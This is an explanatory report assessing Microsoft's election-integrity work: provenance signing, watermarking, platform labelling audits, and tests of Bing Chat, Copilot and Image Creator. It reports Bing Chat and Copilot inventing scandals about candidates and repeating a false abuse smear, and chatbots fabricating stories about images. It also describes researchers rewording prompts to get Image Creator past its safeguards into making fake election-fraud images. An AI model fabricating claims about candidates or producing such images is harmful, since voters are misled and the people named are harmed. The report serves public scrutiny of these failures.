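# Microsoft Democracy Forward's election work: assessments and criticisms

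## What has Microsoft done to protect elections from deepfakes?

Microsoft has used the name Democracy Forward for its team that works on election security, information integrity (keeping false and manipulated material from passing as news) and support for journalism. The team grew out of the Defending Democracy Program, which Microsoft started in 2018, two years after Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee during a US presidential campaign. Its early work dealt with stolen passwords and break-ins. In 2023 Microsoft expanded the work to include deepfakes, and within about a year it had announced most of the measures that outsiders have since assessed.

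A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. Some people at Microsoft use the word only for fakes meant to deceive. Dave Leichtman, the company's senior director of global elections, did so in *Tech and Democracy*, an early 2026 episode of Observations, a British podcast about elections. His example of a good fake was the AI video that Imran Khan's staff made in 2024 using speeches Khan sent them from a Pakistani prison.

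Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it has been changed. Microsoft's tools write that record in a signed form called Content Credentials, which follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group Microsoft helped found. A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, often invisible, that software can detect. Microsoft has not always kept the two terms apart. Its first announcement of a signing tool for campaigns used the phrase "watermarking credentials", which Silicon Republic's *Meta and Microsoft move to protect elections from AI* (2023) quoted.

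### From the Defending Democracy Program to Democracy Forward

AccountGuard and ElectionGuard date from the earlier program. AccountGuard gives people at high risk, such as campaign staff and election officials, extra protection against hackers who work for foreign states and warns them when such hackers target them. By 2024, it was free to Microsoft's cloud email customers in 35 countries. ElectionGuard is free, open-source software that makers of voting systems can build into their machines so that voters can confirm their ballots were counted.

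AccountGuard protected more than 5.4 million mailboxes, according to *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (Smith, 2024), the written testimony that Microsoft's president gave to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The service also covers the personal Microsoft accounts of people at election organizations and their immediate families, because hackers often target those accounts when they can't get into the office ones. Microsoft has since extended AccountGuard to Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, according to the June 2026 version of its *Tech for Society* page. In 2023, ElectionGuard became the first project of an Election Technology Initiative at the Council of State Governments, an association of US state officials.

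Microsoft renamed its Defending Democracy Program "Democracy Forward", but the old name stayed in use for a time. Ginny Badanes, who led the team, was signing posts on Microsoft's policy blog as General Manager, Democracy Forward by January 2023, yet Microsoft kept tagging posts "Defending Democracy Program" until May 2024. Aspen Digital's *Ginny Badanes*, a short biography, describes Democracy Forward as part of a larger Microsoft organization, Technology for Fundamental Rights. It lists the team's duties as protecting elections, parties, campaigns and nonprofits from hacking, countering influence operations (coordinated and usually disguised efforts, often by a state, to sway opinion in another country), teaching media literacy and helping newsrooms. Other parts of Microsoft, including its research labs, Bing and LinkedIn, did much of the company's work on deepfakes, so a criticism of "Microsoft's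 election work" may concern people who were never on the team.

### The five steps of November 2023

On 7 November 2023, *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) set out a five-step plan for the next 14 months, when more than two billion people would have the chance to vote in national elections. The first step addressed deepfakes most directly. Microsoft would give campaigns a tool called Content Credentials as a Service to sign their own pictures and videos, so that viewers could confirm the source and see whether anyone had altered the file afterwards. Silicon Republic reported that the tool would be released as a private preview in spring 2024, first to political campaigns.

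The second step was a Campaign Success Team to advise campaigns on AI and on protecting their own material. The third, the Election Communications Hub, gave election authorities in democratic countries quick access to Microsoft's security and support staff in the days and weeks before a vote. Microsoft also promised to back laws against deceptive deepfakes. Smith later asked Congress to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill to ban materially deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for satire and news. The last step was to have Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show voters authoritative election information. The National Association of State Election Directors supplied Bing with the official election website of every U.S. state and territory.

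Microsoft explained the terms in a 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Intelligence Committee and had asked the company about AI and elections. The letter said that Microsoft offered its services for campaigns and election officials free of charge "where legally allowable". The qualification matters because many countries restrict gifts from companies to public bodies. Leichtman said in the podcast interview that Microsoft often cannot give governments anything free, though it can usually add free security features for an office that is already a customer.

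### The Munich accord and the reporting page

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Microsoft signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pact among technology companies against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Its eight commitments cover the creation of deepfakes, their detection, the companies' response to them, and public awareness. Microsoft counted 20 other signatories in April 2024 and 27 by September.

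That same month Microsoft opened a web page, Microsoft-2024 Elections, for reporting deepfakes. Candidates or their campaigns could use it at any hour to report AI content that falsely depicted the candidate. Ordinary users could report AI-generated falsehoods about how, when or where to vote. Both kinds of report had to concern material on Microsoft's own services, such as LinkedIn, Bing, Skype or Xbox, so the page didn't cover deepfakes on Facebook or X. The page supported a written Microsoft rule against AI-generated audio, video and images that "deceptively fake or alter" a candidate's appearance, voice or actions. Neither the letter to Warner nor Smith's testimony gives the number of reports Microsoft received or the number of items it removed as a result.

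### Tools for signing, checking and detecting

The signing tool reached its users in spring 2024 under a new name, Content Integrity. On 22 April, in Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*, the company widened access to the press, and it conceded there that Content Credentials alone are "not a panacea". The package had three parts:

- A web tool let approved organizations attach Content Credentials to their own authentic images, video and audio.
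- A phone app, which Microsoft built with the verification company Truepic, attached the credentials at the moment of capture.
- A public website let anyone check a file for credentials and read what they recorded.

The first two parts were open only to political campaigns in the US and the EU, election authorities, and selected news organizations around the world. The Decoder, a German outlet that covers AI, reported that British political groups could also apply through the Campaign Success Team, while newsrooms applied through Microsoft's Journalism Hub. Microsoft's offer of free service in the Warner letter covers campaigns and election officials, but the letter lists no price for newsrooms. Smith told the Senate that the app had launched on Android and Apple phones. He did not say how many campaigns or newsrooms had enrolled or how many files they had signed, and the letter doesn't include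 those figures either.

By mid-2024, Microsoft was also labelling its own output, adding Content Credentials to every image from its main consumer generators, including Image Creator and the AI assistant Copilot, and from the image service it sells to businesses through its Azure cloud. LinkedIn had begun showing a small icon on images and videos with these credentials, starting with the main feed.

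To detect fakes that carry no credentials, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab trained models on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-generated content. Microsoft kept these models mostly for its own analysts, but it shared classifiers, data and staff time with TrueMedia, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. TrueMedia offered free checking tools to governments, journalists and civil society groups.

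### Training, grants and public campaigns

Soon after Munich, Microsoft staff began briefing parties, candidates and campaigns on how opponents might use AI against them and on the tools the company offered. The briefings were free where the law allowed. In the letter to Warner, written before the European elections of June 2024, Microsoft forecast hundreds of sessions on four continents, with nearly a thousand participants, by the US election in November. In mid-September, Smith reported more than 150 sessions in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. His total includes public education events at the Republican and Democratic conventions, which may explain some of the difference in attendance.

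In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. Microsoft's *Tech for Society* page still listed the same sum in its March 2026 version. Organizations used the money to teach people about AI. The recipients Microsoft named were Older Adults Technology Services, an affiliate of the American seniors' organization AARP; the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental body; the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit; and C2PA. In the letter Microsoft described projects in the United States, Europe, Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, but did not say how many people they would train.

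The general public saw this work mainly through advertising. Before the European Parliament elections, Microsoft ran a campaign called "Check. Recheck. Vote." in all 27 EU countries, warning people about deepfakes and directing them to official sources of voting information. Similar campaigns followed in France and Britain and then in the United States, along with an online quiz, Real or Not, that asks players to tell AI images from photographs. Smith reported that the campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", and that the American campaign, which was just starting, had reached over six million people and produced more than 30,000 engagements. He did not define "reached" or "engagements". If an engagement is something like a click, fewer than one person in a hundred responded in either case, and the figures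 don't measure whether those who did became harder to fool.

### The Threat Analysis Center

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) employs dozens of people who track foreign influence operations, mainly by Russia, Iran and China. Its election reports are free to the public, and Microsoft also briefs governments and election officials on its findings. MTAC published a forecast alongside the November 2023 plan and several reports on the US race between April and September 2024. The reports cover far more than deepfakes. Much of the Russian material that Smith described to the Senate was staged video with actors, and some of the Iranian activity was email hacking.

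### The 2026 midterms and the present team

After 2024, Microsoft's emphasis shifted to showing election officials how AI could help their own offices. In the summer of 2025, it demonstrated such uses to US secretaries of state, who run elections in most states (Microsoft, 2025). One demonstration checked ballot proofs before printing for more than a dozen common errors, such as misspelled names or missing candidates. Leichtman described similar hands-on workshops, in which officials practise explaining a new election law to voters ten days before a snap election. He added that Microsoft advises against any use of AI in counting votes.

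Leichtman also described a safeguard that the Warner letter mentions only as "guardrails". During an election period, Microsoft blocks its generators from depicting the candidates, using lists it updates with electoral commissions. In early 2026 it had not yet loaded the names for that year's Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections because the filing deadlines had not passed. Microsoft lifts the block outside election periods, which Leichtman defended on grounds of free speech and satire.

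In March 2026, Warner again wrote to technology companies, recommending measures against deceptive election content (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). On September 14, seven weeks before the vote, Microsoft (2026) announced a new round of "Check. Recheck. Vote." The 2024 version had taught voters to watch for deepfakes, while the 2026 version dealt with chatbots and AI summaries as sources of election information. It encouraged voters to look at the sources behind an AI answer, compare them with other credible ones, and rely on official information when they vote. Lisa Reppell, who leads the company's information literacy work, said that AI "shouldn't tell you who to vote for". The next day Microsoft published a post by Badanes, *2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI*.

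Badanes signed that post as General Manager, Tech for Society. She had used the Democracy Forward title in her previous post on the blog, in July 2024, and Smith still referred to "our Democracy Forward team" in his testimony that September. By March 2026 the company's web page for this work was headed Tech for Society, and Aspen Security Forum's *Ginny Badanes*, a more recent biography, says she "previously led" Democracy Forward. Reppell's group is called the Elections and Societal Resilience Team. Microsoft most likely folded Democracy Forward into Tech for Society between late 2024 and early 2026 and stopped using the name. Neither the biography nor the company's page gives a date or a reason, and it is unclear whether Microsoft broke up the old team or only renamed it.

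Leichtman said the current societal resilience team has about seven people, who also work on media literacy, fraud and scams. He is the only one assigned solely to elections, and a project manager helps him. He declined to discuss the budget.

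## Do provenance records and watermarks work against election deepfakes?

Provenance records can prove who published a genuine video, but they can't show that an unmarked video is fake. Even the proof of who published a video works only if the cryptography is sound, social media platforms preserve the record, and voters notice it and know what it means. Tests since 2025 show that platforms often lose or hide the records, and there is little evidence about what voters do with the ones they see.

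Much of the technical evidence comes from Microsoft. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) compared signed records, watermarks and fingerprints in an internal study over several months in 2025. Microsoft has an interest in C2PA's success, but they stated its limits plainly and wrote that no foolproof method exists. They thanked Ginny Badanes, who had led Democracy Forward, among others, for advice.

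### How signing, watermarking and fingerprinting work

When a campaign signs a video, the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a different string.
2. It writes that string into a manifest, together with details such as the date, the camera or AI tool, and the edits.
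3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A digital certificate ties the key to the signer's name.
4. It attaches the signed manifest to the video.

A viewer's software then checks that the certificate belongs to a signer on a trusted list and that nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed. It also recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the viewer has exactly the file that the campaign signed.

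The match doesn't show that the video is true, because a campaign can sign a misleading one. The web tool that Microsoft gave campaigns in 2024 attaches credentials to files they already have, so viewers must rely on the signer's account of how the footage was made. Young and colleagues list false information in records added after the fact as a known weakness.

An encoder adds an invisible watermark by making changes to the picture or sound that are too small for people to notice, and a decoder later looks for the pattern. The watermark can hold an ID number or a short message but not a full edit history. A robust watermark survives most of the ordinary processing that strips a manifest. But detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there, and someone who works out the method can forge a watermark. Companies also have to decide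 whether to make the decoder public, which would let voters check a picture but also let attackers test their methods against it.

Fingerprinting identifies a picture without adding anything to the file. Software calculates a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the picture, so that small edits don't change the hash, and then searches a database for a match. Companies already find copies of known child abuse images this way. The method can recognize only media already in the database. Two different pictures can also have the same fingerprint, so a person should review the matches.

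### A signed video and an unsigned fake

Suppose a campaign signs a genuine video of its candidate and posts it on its website and on a social network, which removes the manifest during the upload. A fake video of the candidate, made with a tool that adds no marks, spreads on the same network.

| What the voter finds | What the voter can conclude from the record | What the voter still doesn't know |
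|---|---|---|
| The genuine video on the campaign's website, with a valid signature | The campaign signed exactly this file | Whether its claims are true |
| The genuine video on the network, with no record | Nothing | Who made it and whether it is real |
| The fake on the network, with no record | Nothing | Who made it and whether it is real |

A careful voter could look for the original on the campaign's website, which would expose a fake made by altering the signed video. This would do little against an invented scene, such as a supposed secret recording of the candidate, because there is no original to compare it with and nobody would expect the campaign to have signed it.

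An invisible watermark would help somewhat if the campaign had added one, because the network could use its ID number to find a stored copy of the manifest. But if the network had also compressed the video, the hash would no longer match. Young and colleagues treat that result as low confidence, because the software can't determine whether someone has changed the content, and they advise against showing the result to the public.

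The best argument for provenance is that honest publishers can prove authorship even if dishonest ones don't cooperate. A newsroom can show that a video with its logo isn't the one it published. A candidate can point to the signature on a real video that opponents dismiss as AI-generated. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

Critics can point out that a missing label proves nothing and that people who make fakes can choose tools that don't add one. Young and colleagues agree, writing that malicious content from open-source models won't carry these marks. They also expect states and organized criminals to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints.

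These arguments are compatible. Giving campaigns a way to sign their own videos makes sense even if no forger cooperates. Adding Content Credentials to every image from Image Creator is a weaker defence, because it identifies only fakes made with Microsoft's generator, and only if their makers leave the record in place.

### What Microsoft found about combining methods

Young and colleagues examined whether the three methods work better together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure cloud service creates and signs the media, applies all three methods and keeps databases that link them. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool could get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the signer had signed. In 16 of those, the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, and in the other four, a watermark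 led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match alone never gave high confidence.

The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean that the system works a third of the time. The paper predicts that most files will yield no usable result until more publishers adopt C2PA. It recommends that AI companies link signed records to invisible watermarks, and that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Showing only those results would give voters fewer misleading answers but leave more files without any answer.

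The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one example, an attacker uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph, and the tool truthfully records that AI edited the picture. If a platform reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated", a real photograph of a candidate looks fake. The study suggests showing viewers where the edit occurred, with a small copy of the original beside it. In another example, the attacker signs an AI image with a stolen certificate and a false statement that a camera took it. Verification software can reject the image only after someone has discovered and reported the theft, which might be too late in the last days of a campaign.

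Signing on an ordinary computer is another weak point. The owner can alter any program on the machine, including the one that writes the manifest, so a valid signature can be attached to false information. Phones are easier to secure. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets certificates indicate how secure the signing device was, but when the study appeared, C2PA had not decided how to show this to viewers.

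AI detectors, which look for traces of generation in the media itself, can fill only part of the gap. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors could reach about 95% accuracy, but only when the media comes from a known generator and nobody has altered it to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult test sets. They also warn that the better a detector gets, the more people will trust its mistakes. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources (*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, 2026). Overall, the tools labeled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. During an election, an error like that would help a politician who wanted to dismiss a real photograph as fake.

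Microsoft's researchers also considered how much the methods would help against 14 kinds of harm, including disinformation and dismissing real evidence as fake. They expected none of the methods to help much against some of these harms, but didn't identify which ones in the study. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow the study's recommendations.

### How LinkedIn and other platforms handle the records

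A signed provenance record can't help voters if the platform removes it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated. They posted it on eight platforms, including LinkedIn, with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was "altered or synthetic", and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to open.

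Microsoft's LinkedIn had said in 2024 that it would use Content Credentials to label AI video. It declined to comment on the record. Andrew Jenks, executive chair of C2PA and a co-author of Microsoft's study, told the Post that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches". The test involved one video from one generator, so it can't give a failure rate. But it should have been an easy case, because the video had a valid record and nobody had tried to hide its origin.

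A larger test gave similar results. Over three weeks, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%, so LinkedIn's was lower. LinkedIn did not respond to Indicator's questions. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

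LinkedIn did better in a second audit, which Indicator carried out before California's labelling law took effect in August 2026. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest share. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram improved on its result in the first audit.

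Some of the remaining misses were probably not LinkedIn's fault. Indicator found that Meta's generator did not seem to add Content Credentials, so other platforms had none to read. Files can also lose their records before they reach a platform. In separate testing for its guide to AI labels, Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could strip the metadata. Still, the best platforms left a third of the AI posts unlabelled, even though the test involved no determined forger.

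The second audit didn't include Microsoft's generators, but Young and colleagues took an image from Microsoft Designer, signed it in February 2026 and posted it on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the user chose to declare the image as AI. This is evidence that Microsoft's system can work from generator to feed, but it rests on a single image that Microsoft staff selected.

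In May 2026, YouTube began automatically detecting and labeling AI video, according to The Washington Times (2026). Creators can contest a label unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata shows that AI generated the whole video.

### Whether labels change what voters believe

There is much less research on viewers than on platforms. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post, which didn't report the size of the study or of the effect. Even if the effect is large, a voter may accept that a video is artificial and still believe what it implies about the candidate.

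Young and colleagues expect that as signed media becomes more common, people may start to distrust unsigned media. That would hurt witnesses such as someone who films a human rights abuse on an old phone. Young and colleagues call for research on how people respond to a mix of signed and unsigned content, and on how to display complicated edit histories. Without that research, it is hard to say whether Content Credentials help voters judge what they see or only make them more suspicious.

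### Chatbots and California's AI Transparency Act

Many voters will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, and most chatbots don't look for a provenance record. As part of a study between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, made fake election images with AI tools and asked chatbots whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some invented stories about the events shown or credited the images to real photographers.

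The Brennan Center repeated its test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The act requires large AI developers to put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a free tool for checking whether content came from those systems. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still failed because they weren't looking for the disclosures.

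Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the original study, said in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that Gemini was the only chatbot tested after August 2 that had read the metadata. Gemini became more accurate and more cautious, telling users that the metadata was only one piece of evidence.

Norden did not discuss Copilot, and it does not appear in Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), a longer account of the tests. Between them, Norden and Ahmed named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. The finding therefore concerns the industry and can't be attributed to Microsoft. Separately, AFP reported in November 2025 that Copilot had called an AI-made image of a protest genuine. Gemini made the same mistake, although AFP traced the image to Google's own Gemini model. One image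 is little evidence of how often Copilot is wrong, and the incident came before the California law.

Norden also complained that the law let each company mark its images in a way that other companies' tools couldn't read. California changed this by amending the law on September 30, 2026. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, hidden disclosures must now follow widely recognized industry standards or be compatible with them. The amendment also extended the law to smaller AI developers and dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Developers must still provide a free checking tool, but it only has to recognize content from their own systems.

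Compliance Week reported that Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, had found that several platforms lacked the checking tools the law requires. The law covers Microsoft, but that alone doesn't show that Microsoft violated it.

Before the law took effect, Young and colleagues objected to its call for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which they considered technically infeasible. The amended version keeps that wording. Young and colleagues also described a later stage of the law that addresses the failure the Post found. From January 2027, two months after the midterms, large online platforms will have to detect provenance records, keep them where technically feasible, and show them to users.

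## Do Microsoft's AI products and business interests work against its election promises?

Microsoft's AI products have sometimes done what its election work is meant to prevent. Bing Chat and its successor Copilot have given voters false information, and Image Creator has produced realistic pictures of election fraud that never happened. Test results vary widely by product and type of question, and the two most detailed tests date from 2023 and 2024, when the technology was much weaker. The company's business interests are harder to assess, because they give it reasons both to protect campaigns and to offer voters unreliable products.

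### Bing Chat and the elections of October 2023

Bing Chat answered questions by searching the web and having OpenAI's GPT-4 model write a reply from the results. In the summer of 2023, the European nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested it on the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all due that October. Their report *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes the method in detail.

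Political scientists and local journalists helped write questions that a voter might type, such as who was running, how to vote and what the polls showed. Software then put the questions to Bing Chat through German and Swiss internet connections, using the default settings. The researchers had prepared 3,515 prompts, but the puzzles Microsoft uses to block automated visitors limited them to 867. They ran many of these repeatedly and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people coded 1,374 of them.

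An answer counted as an error if it contained any false statement. It counted as evasive if it had no error but refused to answer, changed the subject, disputed the question's framing or warned that the information might be incomplete. The rest counted as accurate. By this method, 420 answers (31%) contained errors, 538 (39%) were evasive and 416 (30%) were accurate. The nonprofits rounded the error rate up to "one third".

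The 30% figure understates how often Bing Chat was right, because correct answers with a disclaimer were counted as evasive. A single coder classified most of the answers, and a second reviewed only those the first was unsure about.

Results differed sharply by language:

| Language of the question | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
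| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |

The researchers used French only for questions about Switzerland, so the country rather than the language may explain some of the gap. Even so, Bing Chat did best in English, which is not an official language in any of the three places.

Many errors came from outdated information. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the Christian Democrats' lead candidate in Hesse, although he had left politics more than a year earlier. It got the candidates wrong on 21 August and right on 24 August, then made the same kind of mistake a week later. The correct names were online throughout, and accuracy didn't improve as the elections approached.

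Bing Chat also made up some answers. It falsely stated that a lobbying group financed by drug companies had paid a Swiss member of parliament to promote legal cannabis. It sometimes attributed false polling figures to news outlets that had reported the correct ones.

Shortly before the German votes, the researchers sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft's German office replied that accurate election information is "essential for democracy" and that it had made significant improvements and corrected some of the answers. Microsoft also recommended the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics but left "Balanced" as the default.

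A small retest about a month later suggested that Microsoft had fixed several of the reported examples but not their cause. Bing Chat reported Bavarian polls correctly and declined to recommend Telegram channels about the Swiss elections. It had earlier suggested four, three of them extremist or close to it. But it still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong cantons, and when the researchers asked three times why a politician faced corruption allegations, it made up a story twice.

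In its November 2023 election plan, Microsoft promised to give voters authoritative information through Bing and to help candidates protect themselves from false content. In the AlgorithmWatch press release *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, Helming argued that Microsoft's own chatbot undermined both promises by misquoting reliable sources and inventing scandals about candidates. The criticism is fair, because the plan dealt mainly with what other people might do with AI.

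### Image Creator and fake evidence of fraud

In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors technology companies, tested whether image generators would make disinformation about that year's US presidential election. It tried 40 prompts on each of four tools: Image Creator, Midjourney, DreamStudio and OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus. Half the prompts asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and half asked for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation.

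Researchers tried each prompt as written and then reworded it to get around the safeguards, for instance by describing a candidate without naming him. A run counted as a failure if either version produced an image that matched the prompt and that at least two of three researchers judged realistic and able to mislead people. Because the tools often return several images at once, one such image was enough.

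Image Creator blocked all 20 prompts about candidates but failed on 15 of the 20 about voting (75%), the worst result of the four tools on the voting prompts. The center reported an overall failure rate of 38% (15 of 40 runs), which doesn't show this difference.

The images made by Microsoft's generator included boxes of ballots in a dumpster, election workers damaging voting machines, and a Florida polling station with a "CLOSED" sign. Microsoft's rules for the tool already banned deceptive content about election integrity. The most likely explanation is that a request for a famous person is easier to detect than a harmful use of an ordinary scene, since a ballot box or a closed community center can also appear in an innocent picture.

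The test shows what a persistent user could get, but not how often ordinary users got it. Its 20 voting prompts are also too few for fine comparisons, such as between ChatGPT Plus, which failed on 11, and Image Creator, which failed on 15. DreamStudio's lower rate came partly from pictures too clumsy to be believed, not from better safeguards. CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* contrasted the results with the pledges that AI companies had made before the year's elections. Microsoft had signed the AI Elections Accord only weeks earlier.

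### Shane Jones and the European Commission

In March 2024, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board to warn about Copilot Designer, as Microsoft's image generator was then called. He had tested it in his own time and found that it produced violent and sexual images from fairly innocent prompts. Jones said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for employees' concerns and was committed to addressing them.

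Jones's complaint was mostly about issues other than elections, so it adds little to the evidence on election images. It is more relevant to how Microsoft handled the product's weaknesses. According to Jones, managers knew about them and kept selling the product to the public.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, including Bing, to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission told AlgorithmWatch in 2023 that the Bing Chat findings were highly relevant to the law, and reserved the right to act.

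In March 2024 the Commission asked Bing and several other large services how they were managing the risks of generative AI. In May it said Microsoft had not supplied internal documents and data on Copilot in Bing and Image Creator. It sent the company a binding demand for them and could have fined it for missing the deadline. The Commission's concerns included invented answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters. Microsoft said it had been cooperating. The demand shows that regulators took the risk seriously, but they had not found that Bing had broken the law.

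### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of abusing a pupil when he was a teacher. The speaker, probably generated with AI, claimed to be that pupil.

In the opinionated newsletter article *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, Shalev (2026) reported that someone opened the X account in September with a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month before posting the video. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers also shared it. The man whose identity was stolen told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me". The San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault.

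More than 850,000 people viewed the video on its first day, before X suspended the account, Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Graphika, which analyses social networks, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

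Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Copilot, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Neither Google nor Microsoft answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

Given the question's wording, a flat "no" would also have been misleading, because someone had accused Talarico. A good answer would have explained that the accusation came from an unverified video on a suspicious account, or at least that no reliable source supported it.

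Brandt blamed a "data void", a period when people are asking about a new claim but reliable outlets haven't yet reported on it. A chatbot that relies on the web may then find little except the claim itself. She thought Storm-1516 might have benefited from this by accident rather than by targeting chatbots. She argued that AI companies should make their tools warn users when the evidence is thin, especially close to an election.

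Microsoft knew about the risk. In September it had written that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context", and its "Check. Recheck. Vote." campaign was telling voters to look at the sources behind AI answers. That advice is sound, but it asks voters to catch a failure that Microsoft was better placed to prevent. The case involves only one question about one video, so it can't show how often Copilot repeats such claims.

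NewsGuard also has a business interest in how AI companies are assessed. Its *Media Imposter Tracking Center* web page advertises reliability ratings and safety products for them. Microsoft's Defending Democracy Program became a NewsGuard partner in 2018, and Microsoft later made NewsGuard's ratings free in its Edge browser. NewsGuard therefore has a reason to avoid offending Microsoft, but also a reason to show that AI companies need its products. It does not seem to have spared Microsoft in the Talarico case.

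### Copilot's other results in 2026

Chatbots did better on false stories that had been circulating longer. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including Copilot.

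NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. By that standard, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time on average. They also left the false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. NPR's article did not report Copilot's score separately, so the average shows only that Copilot belonged to a group that did well.

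The AI summaries at the top of Bing's search results failed to debunk the false stories most of the time, while Google's summaries usually succeeded. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Microsoft said its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR shared the failed questions, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. As in 2023, Microsoft addressed the examples researchers had sent it, which doesn't show how Bing would handle new false stories.

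The availability of fact-checks can explain why the NPR results and the Talarico case differ. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about research in which AI tools made more mistakes when reliable sources were scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve chatbots' answers. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories in the NPR test, but the Talarico video was a day old. A chatbot can therefore do well on known propaganda and still fail on a new smear in the last weeks of a campaign.

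Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that Copilot also had trouble with routine questions about voting. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned a study of seven AI products in 63 close midterm races. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers by late October.

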